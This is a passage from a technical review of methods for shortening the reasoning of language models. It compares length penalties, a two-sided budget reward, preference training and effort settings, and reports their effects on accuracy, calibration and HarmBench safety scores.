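The effects on R1-Distill-1.5B were also small. Over 1,379 mathematics and science questions, responses were 3.1% shorter than with DECS, and accuracy on a single attempt was the same, at 62.1%. The share of questions the model got right at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Changing only the repetition penalty gave nearly the same results as DECS, so most of the benefit came from the labels.

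Separating useful steps from waste addresses the cause of the problem, but the default settings protect passages that set up the reasoning, not those that revise it. A version that also reduced the penalty on revision produced longer responses and slightly higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues preferred the default, which saves more tokens.

### Penalising early failure

Xia and colleagues use a two-sided reward to keep their steering model from stopping early on hard questions. A right answer earns 1, minus half the fraction by which it exceeds the token budget. A wrong answer loses half the fraction by which it exceeds or falls short of the budget. The table compares these rewards, for a budget of 10,000 tokens, with those under a penalty only for exceeding the budget and those under a uniform penalty of 0.00005 per token.

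| Response | Two-sided | Overspending only | Uniform charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Right, 14,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 14,000 tokens | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The uniform token penalty gives a quick failure a higher reward than a slow one, and the two-sided reward reverses that. Xia and colleagues tested the difference on the 2024 AIME, with R1-Distill-7B doing the reasoning. With a budget of about 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 60.0% with the two-sided reward and 46.7% without its penalty for stopping early. Without that penalty, the model used only about 5,500 tokens, however many more it was allowed. The gap of 20 correct answers in 150 attempts is too large to put down to chance alone, though the attempts cover only 30 problems. With a budget of 2,500 tokens,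 the penalty for stopping early made no clear difference.

The reward could discourage a model from saying that a question has no answer, a problem that accuracy tests don't show. If the scoring counted this response as wrong, a model that recognised the problem after 2,000 tokens and said so would lose 0.4, but it would lose nothing if it used up the budget and then guessed. In training that includes unanswerable questions, the reward would have to count a justified "I don't know" as right.

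Because the steering model is separate, training never changes the reasoning model's parameters. The steering model chooses a strategy for each step, such as planning, checking or concluding, and writes the opening words, for instance "Wait, let me verify". A developer can switch it off to restore the original behaviour. However, it has four billion parameters, so running it takes computation. Xia and colleagues estimate that the two models together needed 74% as much computation as a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model working alone, but 99% as much as a 1.5-billion-parameter one, despite generating far fewer tokens.

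### Preferring answers that are short and good

Only one of these remedies was tested for safety. Zeng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They took the pairs from two public collections of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences, and kept only those in which the preferred answer was also the shorter one. Training on these pairs therefore never favours a shorter answer over a better one, whereas a uniform penalty can.

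DPO scores each response by how much more likely training has made it, without a separate reward. Here the score is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the response's probability after training divided by its probability before. If the preferred response becomes 20 times as likely and the rejected one becomes one-twentieth as likely, their scores are about +0.3 and −0.3. Training widens the gap between the scores, with diminishing returns as the gap grows.

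Zeng and colleagues call the method alignment-aware, but it trains on general preference pairs, none chosen to teach refusal. The method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH by 19.3% with no loss of accuracy. The HarmBench score still fell from 68.8% to 65.0%, or by about 15 of the 400 prompts, compared with a drop of 10 or 11 points for the L1 versions. The model completed harmful agent tasks at the same rate as before, and its scores on unanswerable questions and across languages fell by less than a point.

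The preference method did much better than L1, but it also shortened responses less. On the exam questions in 29 languages, it cut the average from 1,394 tokens to 1,038, while L1-Exact cut it to 828. TokenSkip, which has no safety component, lost slightly less than the preference method on HarmBench and cut far more tokens there. So on this model, the preference method's smaller loss compared with L1 isn't good evidence that the preference pairs protected safety.

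The results on two other models are more encouraging. The HarmBench score of R1-Distill-7B rose from 30.5% to 34.8%, and that of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 71.5% to 82.2%, with reasoning barely a quarter as long. Better answers in the training data, rather than shorter ones, could explain these gains. Zeng and colleagues didn't train on pairs with longer preferred answers, which would have separated the effects of quality and length, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish the effect of the data from that of DPO.

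The saving also disappeared on hard problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote 4.5% and 6.7% more than the original and got one fewer of the 30 problems right on each. Developers should want reasoning to stay long on hard problems, but this means the 19.3% saving applies only to easy and moderate mathematics.

### Leaving the choice to the user

A model trained with a single penalty learns one compromise between token use and quality, while effort settings, which have become standard, offer several. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with five or six settings each, as Raschka describes.

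A developer can train a model to follow a setting for how much to reason by putting the setting in the prompt and making the length penalty depend on it, as DeepSeek did. If the penalty per token is 0.00009 at a low setting and 0.000009 at a high one, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.55 at the low setting and 0.955 at the high one. The model learns to be brief when the prompt asks for it and to keep reasoning otherwise. DeepSeek's model loses accuracy on hard problems at low settings, but a user can recover it by choosing a higher setting, an option that a model trained with one uniform penalty doesn't offer.

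A setting is useful only if the model responds to it. Xia and colleagues tested this with their token budgets, and their steering model evidently relied on the remaining-budget figure. When they replaced that figure with random percentages, the system used about 5,000 tokens whatever the real budget was, and its accuracy levelled off at 34.7%. When they removed the figure, the system used about 11,000 tokens and its accuracy levelled off at 53.9%.

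Control over length doesn't protect other behaviour, though. The L1 versions of Qwen3-8B let users set the length and still had the largest losses on HarmBench. The default setting also matters because few users change it, as happened with Claude Code.

### Accuracy as the test of waste

The experiments differ widely in method but very little in what they measured.

| Experiment | Subjects in the accuracy tests | Other properties |
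|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, code, logic, following instructions | Long software tasks |
| *ExpThink* | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, code | None |
| He and colleagues | Mathematics | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, science, general knowledge | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics, science | None |
| Xia and colleagues | Mathematics, science | None |
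| Zeng and colleagues | Mathematics, science, exams in 29 languages | Refusals, harmful agent tasks, unanswerable questions |

None of these experiments measured whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, or whether misleading prompts swayed it more easily after training. This matters because most of these rewards define waste by whether the answers are right. If a model solves a problem eight times out of eight, its checks look unnecessary, and on that problem they probably are. But the training also affects other problems. Li and colleagues applied compression only to mathematics and found that responses became 23% shorter on a test of following instructions and 33% shorter on general knowledge. They present this as a strength, and it does reduce token use. But the model could also learn to skip checks on questions where a check would have exposed a false premise or a reason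 for doubt.

There is some evidence that shortening the reasoning removes checks. In *ExpThink*, the word "wait" became 86% less common in the reasoning and "but" 79% less common, while accuracy rose by two points. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether those checks mattered, because removing such detours in Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment left accuracy unchanged but harmed calibration.
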